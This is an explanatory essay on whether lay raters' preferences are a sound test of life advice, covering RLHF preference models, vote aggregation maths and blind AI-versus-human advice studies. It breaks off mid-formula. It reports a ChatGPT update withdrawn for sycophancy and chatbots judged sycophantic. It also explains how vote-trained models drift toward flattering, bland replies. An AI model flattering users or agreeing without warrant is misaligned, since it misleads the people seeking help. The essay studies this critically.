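# Lay Preference as a Test of Good Life Advice

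## What it means to judge advice by lay preference

Judging advice by lay preference means letting people without relevant professional training decide which of two or more pieces of advice is better. Researchers use this test to compare human and artificial advisers, and companies that build chatbots use it to evaluate and train them. It is popular in large part because questions about a marriage, a job or a family quarrel usually have no established correct answer to check the advice against.

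Suppose Nora's brother is getting married in three weeks. Last month they quarreled over money he had borrowed from their mother, and he called Nora controlling in front of relatives. He has not apologized, and she asks whether she should skip the wedding. One adviser gives a reassuring reply, saying that her hurt makes sense, that she owes nobody her attendance, and that a wedding is one day and she can mend things later if she wants to. Another gives a challenging reply, pointing out that she has described what her brother said but not what she said to him, and that an absence from a wedding is hard to take back. This adviser adds that she could phone him this week, or go to the ceremony and leave before dinner.

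If Nora had asked for code, a rater could run it to see whether it worked. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) grants that training on people's preferences works well for tasks like this, where success or failure is immediately clear. A rater can't check the advice Nora wants this way. Both advisers have heard only one side of the quarrel, so they don't know whether her brother is a bully or has a fair complaint. If she stays home, nobody will learn what would have happened if she had gone. Even someone who could see both futures might struggle to rank them. Suppose that staying away brings a calm year and a lasting coolness with her brother, while going brings a miserable afternoon and, much later, a friendship. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about which life is better, and theories of well-being differ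 on the same question.

Roughly 6% of conversations with the chatbot Claude seek personal guidance on questions like Nora's, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a random million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?"), excluding requests for general information or opinion. About 38,000 conversations qualified, and 12% of those were about relationships.

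The share of ChatGPT conversations that count as life advice depends heavily on the definition. A 2025 OpenAI study put advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, at 1.9% of conversations, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. A later internal OpenAI document put life advice in general at about 15%, nearly half of it about conflicts with other people, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), which cites The New York Times. OpenAI did not publish the document, so outsiders cannot check how it counted. Conflicts with other people alone would make up well over three times the 1.9% in the earlier study, though some of that gap may be real growth in use.

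### Three questions behind one vote

Show a rater the two replies to Nora and ask which is better. The rater might be answering any of these:

- Which reply do I like?
- Which reply would Nora want right now?
- Which reply would do Nora the most good?

The answers can differ even for a single rater. Imagine a rater who cut off her own sister years ago and never regretted it. She likes the reassuring reply because it is what she would have wanted to hear. She guesses that Nora wants it too, since people who ask whether they may skip something are often hoping for permission. But Nora mentioned that she and her brother used to talk every Sunday, and on reflection the rater thinks Nora would be better off going. If the rater only votes for "the better reply", we can't tell which of these judgments she based her vote on.

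Instructions to raters seldom specify whether to choose the reply they like, the one the asker wants, or the one that would lead to the best result. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a typical instruction, "Determine which response is more helpful", above a question about interesting flavorings for beef patties. For a question like this, the same reply probably meets all three criteria. Even so, the winning reply in that example included an odd aside about mayonnaise as a weapon, while the losing one suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants instead picked the answer they "would prefer to receive", on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Raters can follow that wording faithfully by judging only which answer they like, without considering long-term effects.

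Raters may interpret "helpful" differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models on people's votes, notes that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. In Nora's case, raters who read it as "supportive" would tend to choose the reassuring reply, and raters who read it as "actionable" would tend to choose the challenging one, which includes a phone call and a plan. The raters could therefore split evenly without disagreeing about Nora. Asking the same people again would not reveal this, since a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers.

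The difference between what a recipient wants now and what is good for her can also be too small to see in any one comparison. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. That answer is fine on any given evening, but hearing it for several weeks can lead the user to put off looking at the situation honestly. A rater who sees only one evening's exchange has no reason to mark the answer down.

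All three questions are about the rater or Nora. The result will also affect her brother and mother, but a vote on which reply serves Nora best doesn't account for them unless the rater chooses to consider them.

### Who does the rating

Nora, who receives the advice, is the obvious person to rate it. She knows the history, cares about the outcome, and will live with it. But she is also angry and a party to the quarrel, and she rates the two replies before trying either one. She would be better informed a year after the wedding, though few studies wait that long.

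Paid outside raters compare two replies to a stranger after reading a paragraph about her. They are convenient because a hundred of them can vote on the same pair, while there is only one recipient. They have no hurt feelings for a reply to soothe, so they may judge the challenging reply more fairly than Nora would. But they also risk nothing by endorsing bold advice, since they are not the ones who could lose a brother.

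Scores on advice forums are plentiful and free, but they come from readers who choose which stories to open and whether to vote. These readers can often see how earlier voters scored a reply, and they may be voting on who behaved badly more than on what the person asking should do next.

Another kind of lay rater is the chatbot user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down. Like Nora, this user rates advice they received themselves, but they usually see only one reply, so the rating records satisfaction rather than a comparison. Ratings also come only from users who bother to press a button. Claude's interface places the two buttons under every reply, and pressing one shares the conversation with Anthropic. OpenAI also collects thumbs data, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up from Nora would be harder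 to interpret, since she might press it out of relief.

A result from one of these groups may not hold for another. If paid outside raters favor an adviser in 70% of comparisons, we learn little about how often people in Nora's position would favor the same adviser, and even less about how their weddings turned out.

### How votes evaluate and train language models

A language model is the kind of system that produces a chatbot's replies. The simplest way to evaluate one by preference is a pairwise comparison, in which two models, or a model and a person, answer the same question and a rater picks the reply they prefer. After many comparisons, researchers report a win rate, the share that each side won. They can add up the votes with several formulas, which do not always give the same result. Companies also test models on their own customers. Before a launch, for example, OpenAI gives a candidate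 version of ChatGPT to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

Training on votes goes further, because it changes the model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ghafouri and colleagues describe in three stages. First, raters compare pairs of replies. Next, engineers train a second model, the preference model, to predict the raters' choices. Many papers call it a reward model, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as "a model of human preferences that acts as a reward function". Given a question and a reply, it produces a number that estimates how well the reply would do with raters. Finally, the language model writes replies, the preference model scores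 them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect in bulk. A preference model saves labor because it can score any number of new replies, including replies to questions that no rater saw. If Nora asks a model trained this way about her brother's wedding, the answer will lean toward whatever tended to win raters' votes on other people's troubles. If the raters were mostly reporting what they liked, then the training rewards likable replies, whatever the instructions said about helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that preference models generally learn to predict the majority's choice. Even a close vote can therefore strongly influence the scores, which don't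 show that the minority was large.

Current systems use lay votes along with other measures. OpenAI's criteria for rewarding answers include whether they are correct, whether they are safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The balance among these criteria matters. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a ChatGPT update, launched the update partly because test users liked it, and withdrew it within days for sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement and flattery. Anthropic has since used a procedure without lay raters for relationship advice. Claude writes two replies to an invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude grades them by how well they follow the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. This replaces the crowd's judgment with that of the people who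 wrote the statement, as interpreted by a model. It doesn't establish which advice is right, and Anthropic says that what good guidance is, and how to measure it, remain open questions.

### Preference as evidence and preference as definition

Suppose that 80 of 100 outside raters choose the reassuring reply. Nora stays home, and two years later she wishes someone had talked her out of it. Were the raters wrong?

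On one reading of the criterion, preference as evidence, votes indicate which advice is better, but a majority can be mistaken. On this reading, the raters may well have been wrong. Nora's regret does not prove that they were, since a sensible choice can turn out badly, but it is some evidence against them, and many such cases would be strong evidence.

Preference as definition is the view that better advice is whatever advice people prefer, perhaps under specified conditions. Someone who holds it can say that the reassuring reply was better because the raters preferred it, and that regret doesn't change this. Few people will be comfortable with that, so defenders of the view usually reply that the preference that counts is Nora's own, once she is calm and knows the facts, rather than the raters'. Each such condition makes the definition more plausible, but also moves it further from anything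 a hundred strangers can provide through quick ratings.

Empirical research bears mainly on preference as evidence. A vote is good evidence only if it reflects a settled judgment, and sometimes it doesn't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Participants chose the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The paper left those weaker votes out of its later tests. The sample was tiny, and the replies differed in how a chatbot used stored memories, so the numbers may not apply to advice about family quarrels. Ghafouri and colleagues worked with larger sets of existing ratings and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.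 They accept that people have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they doubt this for judgments that depend on values, such as those about emotional support and controversial advice.

Raters' votes can be consistent and still wrong. Checking them requires following recipients after the conversation ends and comparing their outcomes with the raters' choices. Transcripts do not contain those outcomes. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people afterwards. A follow-up study also needs a measure of benefit other than raters' votes, and choosing one means taking a position on what makes a life go better.

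The case for defining good advice as the advice people prefer rests mainly on philosophical argument, since no experiment could show that people prefer the worse advice if "better" just means "preferred". Much of the view's appeal comes from a worry about paternalism: if Nora's preference does not decide what is good advice for her, somebody else's values will. Anderson and colleagues, who want chatbots to offer a mode that aims at long-term well-being, take this worry seriously. They propose that users opt in, choose whether the chatbot should act as a coach or merely carry out requests, and keep the power to overrule it. Users would then express a preference by choosing their adviser in advance. On a calm day, Nora might well choose an adviser whose reply she would vote down on the evening after the quarrel. Anyone who defines good advice as the advice she prefers has to say which of those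 two choices counts.

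## How individual votes are turned into a verdict

Suppose 100 outside raters compare the two replies to Nora and 70 of them choose the reassuring one. Its win rate is 70%.

The win rate depends on how researchers treat ties. An adviser with 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties has a win rate of 65% if each tie counts as half a win, and 71% if researchers drop the ties. Chance also affects the win rate. For 70 wins out of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%, so another 100 raters of the same kind could easily give a result several percentage points higher or lower.

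### From win rates to scores

A win rate also depends on the opposition. An adviser who wins 70% of comparisons against careless advisers may be worse than one who wins 55% against good ones. Researchers who rank many advisers therefore convert the votes into scores that take the opponents into account, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor has a score s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

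P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. We can run the formula backwards to find the gap in scores from a win rate. If A wins 70% of the time, its odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is about 0.85, so A's score is about 0.85 above B's. The Elo system used in chess measures the same gap in different units, with 400 points for odds of ten to one, which puts A about 147 points ahead.

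Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score shows only how an adviser compares with the others in the pool. An adviser can score high even if everyone in the pool gives bad advice. The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A scores 0.85 above B, and B scores 0.85 above C, A should beat C about 84% of the time.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. A visitor types any question, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site asks for comparisons because it would be hard to get so many people to grade replies by the same standard. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The researchers estimate how often each model beats each of the others,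 find the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit those rates, and calculate a margin of error for each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are clearly higher, so models with overlapping margins can share a rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that reliable scores require unbiased sampling and a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other. If some advisers answered only questions about marriage and the rest answered only questions about work, no comparisons would link the two groups, so there would be no basis for ranking them on one list.

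### What a majority hides

Suppose 60 of 100 raters think the reassuring reply to Nora is better by one point on a ten-point scale. The other 40 think the challenging reply is better by five points, because they fear that Nora will lose her brother. The reassuring reply wins the vote 60 to 40, but if we average the raters' points, the challenging reply wins by 1.4 points.

Now suppose the 40 raters had preferred the challenging reply by only half a point. The vote would still be 60 to 40, but the reassuring reply would now have the higher average score, by 0.4 points. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell the two crowds apart. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem arises even with two replies and unlimited votes, unless the chance of voting for a reply rises in exact proportion to how much the rater prefers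 it.

A win rate doesn't measure how much better a reply is. A reply that wins 90% of comparisons may be much better, or 90% of raters may have found it very slightly better.

Bradley–Terry scores estimate the size of the gap between replies by treating disagreement among raters as noise. The model assumes that all raters share the same underlying judgment and that their votes vary by chance, so a small difference in quality produces a nearly even split and a large one produces near-unanimity. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) confirms that, with enough votes from such raters, the model recovers how much they value each reply, but that this is not guaranteed when raters value different things.

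A 70% win rate for the reassuring reply could mean that each rater has a 70% chance of choosing it on any given day, or that 70% of raters would always choose it and the rest never would. Asking everyone again would help distinguish these cases. In the first case, raters would repeat their choice only 58% of the time, about as often as the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their weak preferences. In the second, raters would always repeat their choice, and the 0.85 gap would measure how many people prefer each reply, not how much better the reassuring one is.

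*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which ignoring the strength of people's preferences does harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes, including votes on whether to show information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while the students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal. The result also depends on the mix of customers who vote.

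But the same paper warns that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A five-point preference from one rater may be no stronger than a two-point preference from another, and raters who know that strength counts have a reason to exaggerate. Strong preferences from outside raters are also hard to interpret, because these raters have nothing at stake in Nora's family. A rater who prefers the challenging reply by five points may have noticed a risk that the others missed, which would make her strong preference useful evidence, or she may just give extreme ratings.

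Raters often find it hard to put a number on quality, so *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) measures strength of preference by asking how much they would pay for an improvement. This gives a common unit, though a rich rater can offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to decide can also be informative. They also report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater, rather than one, are enough to distinguish an indifferent crowd from one split between strong opposing views.

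Pooling votes across questions also hides how strong each preference is. An adviser could write slightly nicer replies to 90 questions about gifts and seating plans but give dangerous advice on ten questions about violent partners. If raters judged every pair correctly, this adviser would have a win rate of 90%.

### What a preference model does with disagreement

A preference model has to give each reply a single score, even when raters disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what happens when the disagreement comes from factors that are not in the model's data, which they call hidden context. The customers' incomes in the Pell Grant example are hidden context, as is each rater's understanding of the word "helpful".

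They prove that under these conditions standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of being preferred to the other replies. Halpern and colleagues also set out the proof. When the Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes as well as possible, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual averages.

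Adding a third reply shows why this matters. This noncommittal reply tells Nora that either choice would be understandable and that she should do what feels right. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the challenging reply first, the noncommittal one second and the reassuring one last. The other 45 rank the noncommittal reply first, the reassuring one second and the challenging one last. The table gives the percentage of raters who prefer each row's reply to each column's.

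| Reply | Against challenging | Against noncommittal | Against reassuring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Noncommittal | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Reassuring | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the challenging reply to each of the others. Yet the noncommittal reply has the highest average, so a preference model trained on these votes would give it the highest score, and the language model would learn to write more replies like it. The challenging reply would have won if the raters had compared only those two, but it loses when the reassuring reply is added, even though the reassuring reply is nobody's first choice.

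Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count, which favors replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable over replies with narrower but stronger support. Critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. Rewarding a widely acceptable compromise makes sense for some questions, but Nora has to decide within three weeks, and a reply that nobody objects to may not help her decide.

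Seemingly minor technical details can reverse the result. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training, so a 55–45 split counts the same as a 100–0 split. Replies then rank by how many pairings they win (the Copeland rule), and the challenging reply comes first. Language models also often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each extra paraphrase of the reassuring reply would give the noncommittal reply another easy win and raise its average.

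The Borda count is a good guide to what the training method aims at, but not an exact prediction for any particular chatbot. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers an ideal case, with unlimited votes, pairs chosen at random, and a preference model free to give each reply any score. Real preference models have to score replies they have never seen, so they link the scores of similar replies. Halpern and colleagues report that this can break even the most basic guarantee, that a reply every rater prefers gets the higher score. In a simplified model, the scores that best fit all the other comparisons can get this one wrong.

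The Borda ranking matches the ranking by the average value raters place on replies if hidden differences among raters add the same kind of random noise to every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that outside such cases, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Life advice is unlikely to meet this condition, since a noncommittal reply will get similar reactions from most people, while a challenging one will divide them.

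Sometimes the votes have no overall winner. Suppose a third of the raters rank the replies challenging, noncommittal, reassuring; another third rank them noncommittal, reassuring, challenging; and the rest rank them reassuring, challenging, noncommittal. Two thirds then prefer the challenging reply to the noncommittal one, two thirds prefer the noncommittal to the reassuring, and two thirds prefer the reassuring to the challenging. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Bradley–Terry would give all three replies the same score and predict an even split between each pair, although every pair splits two to one. One alternative is to choose among the replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other mix would beat this one on average. Here each reply would appear a third of the time, so chance would determine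 whether Nora heard that she should go to the wedding.

### When a majority is likely to be right

So far the problem has been how to combine what raters prefer. If votes are evidence of which reply is better for Nora, we can also ask how often the majority gets it right. The classic answer is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct, with two conditions:

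- Each voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above 50%.
- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right grows with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted slightly toward the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most will land on that side. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters pushes the majority's chance of being right toward zero.

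| Independent raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is the troubling one for life advice. If raters share a bias that makes them slightly worse than chance, such as a preference for replies that agree with the asker, adding raters makes the verdict more likely to be wrong. A study with 1,001 such raters would also have a very small margin of error.

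The theorem requires that one reply is better regardless of how the raters vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard for "better" need not be a deep moral truth and can be one that people have constructed, provided it was settled before the vote. Nora's own preference once she is calm and informed could be that standard, but the raters' own preferences could not, because a majority can't be mistaken about what the majority prefers. The encyclopedia describes ambiguous questions as the more common problem in politics. In an election, for example, it may be unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. Asking raters for "the better reply" is similarly ambiguous, and a rater who is good at guessing what Nora wants to hear may do worse than chance at judging what would help her.

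Independent votes are also hard to get. Researchers can put raters in separate rooms to keep them from influencing each other, but the votes will still be correlated if they have common causes. All of Nora's raters read the same paragraph, which she wrote while angry and which leaves out what she said to her brother. If the omission misleads one rater, it will probably mislead the others.

For example, suppose that 70% of askers' stories give a fair picture, and raters judge 65% of those correctly. The other 30% are misleading, and raters judge only 35% of those correctly. Overall, each rater is right 56% of the time. If the raters' errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right about 89% of the time. But because they all read the same story, the majority will be right on almost all the fair stories and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, or right about 70% of the time. A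 million raters would do no better, because the same 30% of stories would still mislead most of them.

### How many independent votes a crowd is worth

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough measure of how much information is lost when raters make the same mistakes. If n raters vote, and r is the average correlation between their errors, then the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

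When r is 0, raters make errors independently, and every vote counts in full. When r is 1, all raters are right or wrong together, so their votes count as one. With 101 raters and an r of 0.1, the effective number of independent raters is about 9. If each rater is right 55% of the time, the majority of 9 independent raters is right about 62% of the time, compared with 84% for 101.

Adding raters cannot fix this, because the effective number never rises above 1/r, which here is 10. Halving r to 0.05 would raise the effective number for the same 101 votes from about 9 to about 17. Researchers might do that by recruiting raters with more varied experience, or by showing some of them the brother's side of the story. Using more stories helps with errors caused by misleading details in Nora's account, because those details won't recur in the next person's and such errors tend to cancel out over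 hundreds of questions. It doesn't help with a general taste for flattery, which affects the votes on every question.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models acting as judges. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Giving more weight to the more accurate models added only 0.2 percentage points.

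People did better in the same study. Across three sets of questions, ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. A figure of 0.1 is therefore plausible for human raters, but it was not measured on life advice, and judging whether one sentence implies another is very different from judging a family quarrel. Kohli also drew answers at random from the pool of 100 rather than following actual groups of ten. The majority answer among the 100 was treated as correct, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct. This way of estimating r would therefore miss a bias that most raters share, which is the main worry with advice.

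### Why agreement does not show correctness

Researchers often report how closely raters agree, but they calculate agreement from the votes alone, so high agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. Suppose 80 of 100 raters choose the reassuring reply. Every agreement statistic is the same whether that reply is better for Nora, and 80% of the raters are right, or the challenging reply is better, and only 20% are.

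Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If raters split evenly between two replies and one is better, half of the raters must be wrong. High agreement rules out that problem and suggests that the raters were responding to something in the replies rather than voting at random, but it doesn't show whether they were responding to good advice or to a warm tone.

Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the voters' errors are correlated. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

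Comparing raters with experts is a stronger test, because experts' mistakes may have different causes. Chiang and colleagues defend the votes on their website partly by arguing that they agree well with expert raters. This agreement is good evidence for questions about code or chemistry, because experts know things the crowd doesn't and can often check the answer. It is weaker evidence for questions like Nora's, where a family therapist may spot what is missing from her account but can't check the answer either.

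## Blind comparisons of AI and human advice, and the effect of length and style

In a blind comparison, raters see two replies without knowing who wrote them. This stops them from voting for or against AI on principle, but they can still favor a reply because it is longer, tidier or friendlier. A win for AI may therefore owe more to presentation than to the advice itself.

### ChatGPT against newspaper columnists

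In 2023, Howe, Fay and colleagues reported an early test of this kind in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They picked five questions at random from each of ten well-known advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. They put each question to GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT, and kept its first answer without asking it to be empathetic. After removing phrases that gave away the writer, they recruited 404 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and showed each person one question with both answers. Participants said which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful, and better overall.

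*Move over, agony aunt* (Howe, 2023) reports that ChatGPT won on all five qualities, with about three-quarters of participants choosing its answer each time. But its answers averaged 281 words, against 142 for the columnists. The researchers ran the survey again with 401 participants, telling ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had. Its answers now averaged 143 words, and it still won on every quality. The paper shows the win rates only on a chart, but we can calculate them for this second survey from the test statistics: about 77% for more complete, 75% for more balanced, 74% for more helpful, 73% for better and 69% for more empathetic.

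Extra length therefore can't explain the whole result, but tone might. In one question, a marine biologist in California said she had fallen in love with a man about to move to the Rocky Mountains but thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. ChatGPT called her situation "incredibly challenging", raised the idea of a coastal town near mountains, and said that whatever she chose should feel right for both of them. The columnist asked what the hell she was talking about and told her to pull herself together and try long distance for six months.

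A rater who chose ChatGPT's answer here might have liked its polite tone, or might have thought six months of long distance was a bad idea. ChatGPT's answer also resembles the noncommittal reply to Nora, which hardly anyone would object to. Columnists write partly to entertain readers who don't have the problem, so a joke that works in a newspaper may do badly in a survey about empathy. Asking about five qualities doesn't settle which of these mattered, because the win rates are close together and raters who liked an answer overall may have preferred it on every quality.

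After voting, participants learned that a computer had written one of the answers. They couldn't reliably tell which one, with 54% guessing correctly in the original survey and 49% in the length-matched one. The researchers then asked participants who should answer a social dilemma of their own if both the question and the reply were written. A human was the choice of 77% in the original survey and 85% in the length-matched one. More than half of the participants in the length-matched survey must therefore have judged ChatGPT's answer better and also wanted a human to answer them.

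These choices can be consistent, since someone may want an adviser who can be held responsible, or who knows what a family quarrel feels like, even if a machine gives the better answer. But both choices are lay preferences, and they favor different advisers. Howe and colleagues suggest that participants might have been more willing to consult ChatGPT if they had known which answer it wrote. Research on labels gives some reason to doubt this. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people felt less satisfied with a reply, and found it less empathetic, when it was labeled as AI-written. People who consult a chatbot usually know it is a chatbot, so a blind win rate may overstate how well some of them would receive the same words.

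### GPT-4 against The Ethicist

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, came closer to matching the AI and human advice in style as well as length. They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his New York Times column. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and revised their instructions until its answers resembled his in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's averaged 343.

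The raters were 100 people from Prolific (a site that pays people to take surveys), 90 Wharton MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics and five clergy). Some raters saw one reply at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both replies and chose the one they thought would be more useful to the person with the dilemma.

| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Choices won by GPT-4 |
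|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The paper's text gives the number of MBA choices as 251, but its tables give 263, which is the sum of GPT-4's 135 wins and Appiah's 128.

Every group gave the AI and human advice nearly equal average scores, even on Prolific, where raters chose GPT-4's advice in 60% of direct comparisons. Because a rater who would give both replies a five still has to pick one, a forced choice can reveal a slight preference that a seven-point scale misses, but it can also make that preference look important.

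GPT-4's 60% is well below ChatGPT's 73% against the columnists. This would make sense if some of ChatGPT's lead came from its style, because GPT-4 was imitating Appiah's. But the questions and raters also differed, and Appiah may be harder to beat than the average columnist.

### What the gap between lay and expert raters can show

Only the Prolific raters showed a statistically significant preference for GPT-4, but the data don't establish that laypeople favor AI advice more than experts do. Just 12 experts made direct choices. Even if we treat their 110 choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's win rate runs from about 46% to 65%, which includes both an even split and the Prolific raters' 60%.

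The evidence that MBA students differ from Prolific raters is somewhat stronger, with intervals of about 45% to 57% and 56% to 64%. These intervals are still too narrow, because each rater voted on several dilemmas and one person's votes are probably correlated. If the difference is real, expertise in ethics probably doesn't explain it, since the students had no special training in ethics. Some students and experts wrote to the researchers that they suspected AI had produced some of the advice, which may have affected their votes.

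If a much larger study did find that lay raters prefer an AI adviser and experts prefer a human one, the experts might have noticed something the lay raters missed. In one of the 20 dilemmas, for example, a man asks whether to tell his spouse, a doctor who works long hours, about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. An expert might mark down a reply that discusses his guilt at length but barely mentions that his spouse could have chosen to work less. But experts also have tastes, and a panel of mostly academics may favor replies that read like academic prose.

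Researchers could separate these explanations by showing lay raters the experts' reasons and letting them vote again. Suppose a therapist pointed out that Nora never said what she had told her brother. If raters then switched to the challenging reply, they had probably overlooked something they cared about. If they understood the point and kept their votes, the disagreement would more likely come from taste or values, and training in therapy or ethics wouldn't automatically make the experts' values right for Nora.

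Terwiesch and Meincke also worry that averaging raters' scores penalizes controversial advice. They suggest that a person might gain more from two conflicting replies, rated 1 and 7, than from a single reply rated 5, because the person loses little by ignoring bad advice. That is true only if the recipient can tell which reply is bad, and Nora, who is still furious three weeks before the wedding, might ignore the good one.

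### Newer models and other kinds of advice

Both studies used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Researchers have since run blind tests with newer models. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with popular Reddit comments. The 2023 finding has held up for emotional support. In the studies reviewed in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, outside raters judged AI replies more empathetic than human ones, even when doctors or professional supporters wrote the human replies.

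In some of these comparisons, the AI beat people who had put little effort into their answers. Howe and colleagues chose advice columnists partly to avoid this. In an earlier comparison by Ayers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 beat doctors whose answers on Reddit averaged 52 words and mostly gave medical information.

Effort may matter in live conversations too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person before making it, while a third group got no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. In the chat logs, the chatbots offered more facts and more often stated an opinion and gave reasons for their recommendations. These differences are in content as well as style, and they suggest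 that the human advisers put in less work. Donations did not differ between the groups.

Raters don't always prefer AI advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), they scored expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They found the AI advice harder to read than advice from experts or an online community, and more likely to mislead someone who knows little about money. The experts led in readability by 0.47 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert reply would be rated more readable than a randomly chosen AI reply about 63% of the time. Fluent writing may help AI win votes on family quarrels, but raters don't find its writing clearer on every subject.

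### Estimating how many votes length and formatting win

Howe and colleagues dealt with length by collecting new answers. Researchers who already have a large set of votes can instead estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The best-known example comes from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site at the time, adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

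P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × z)))

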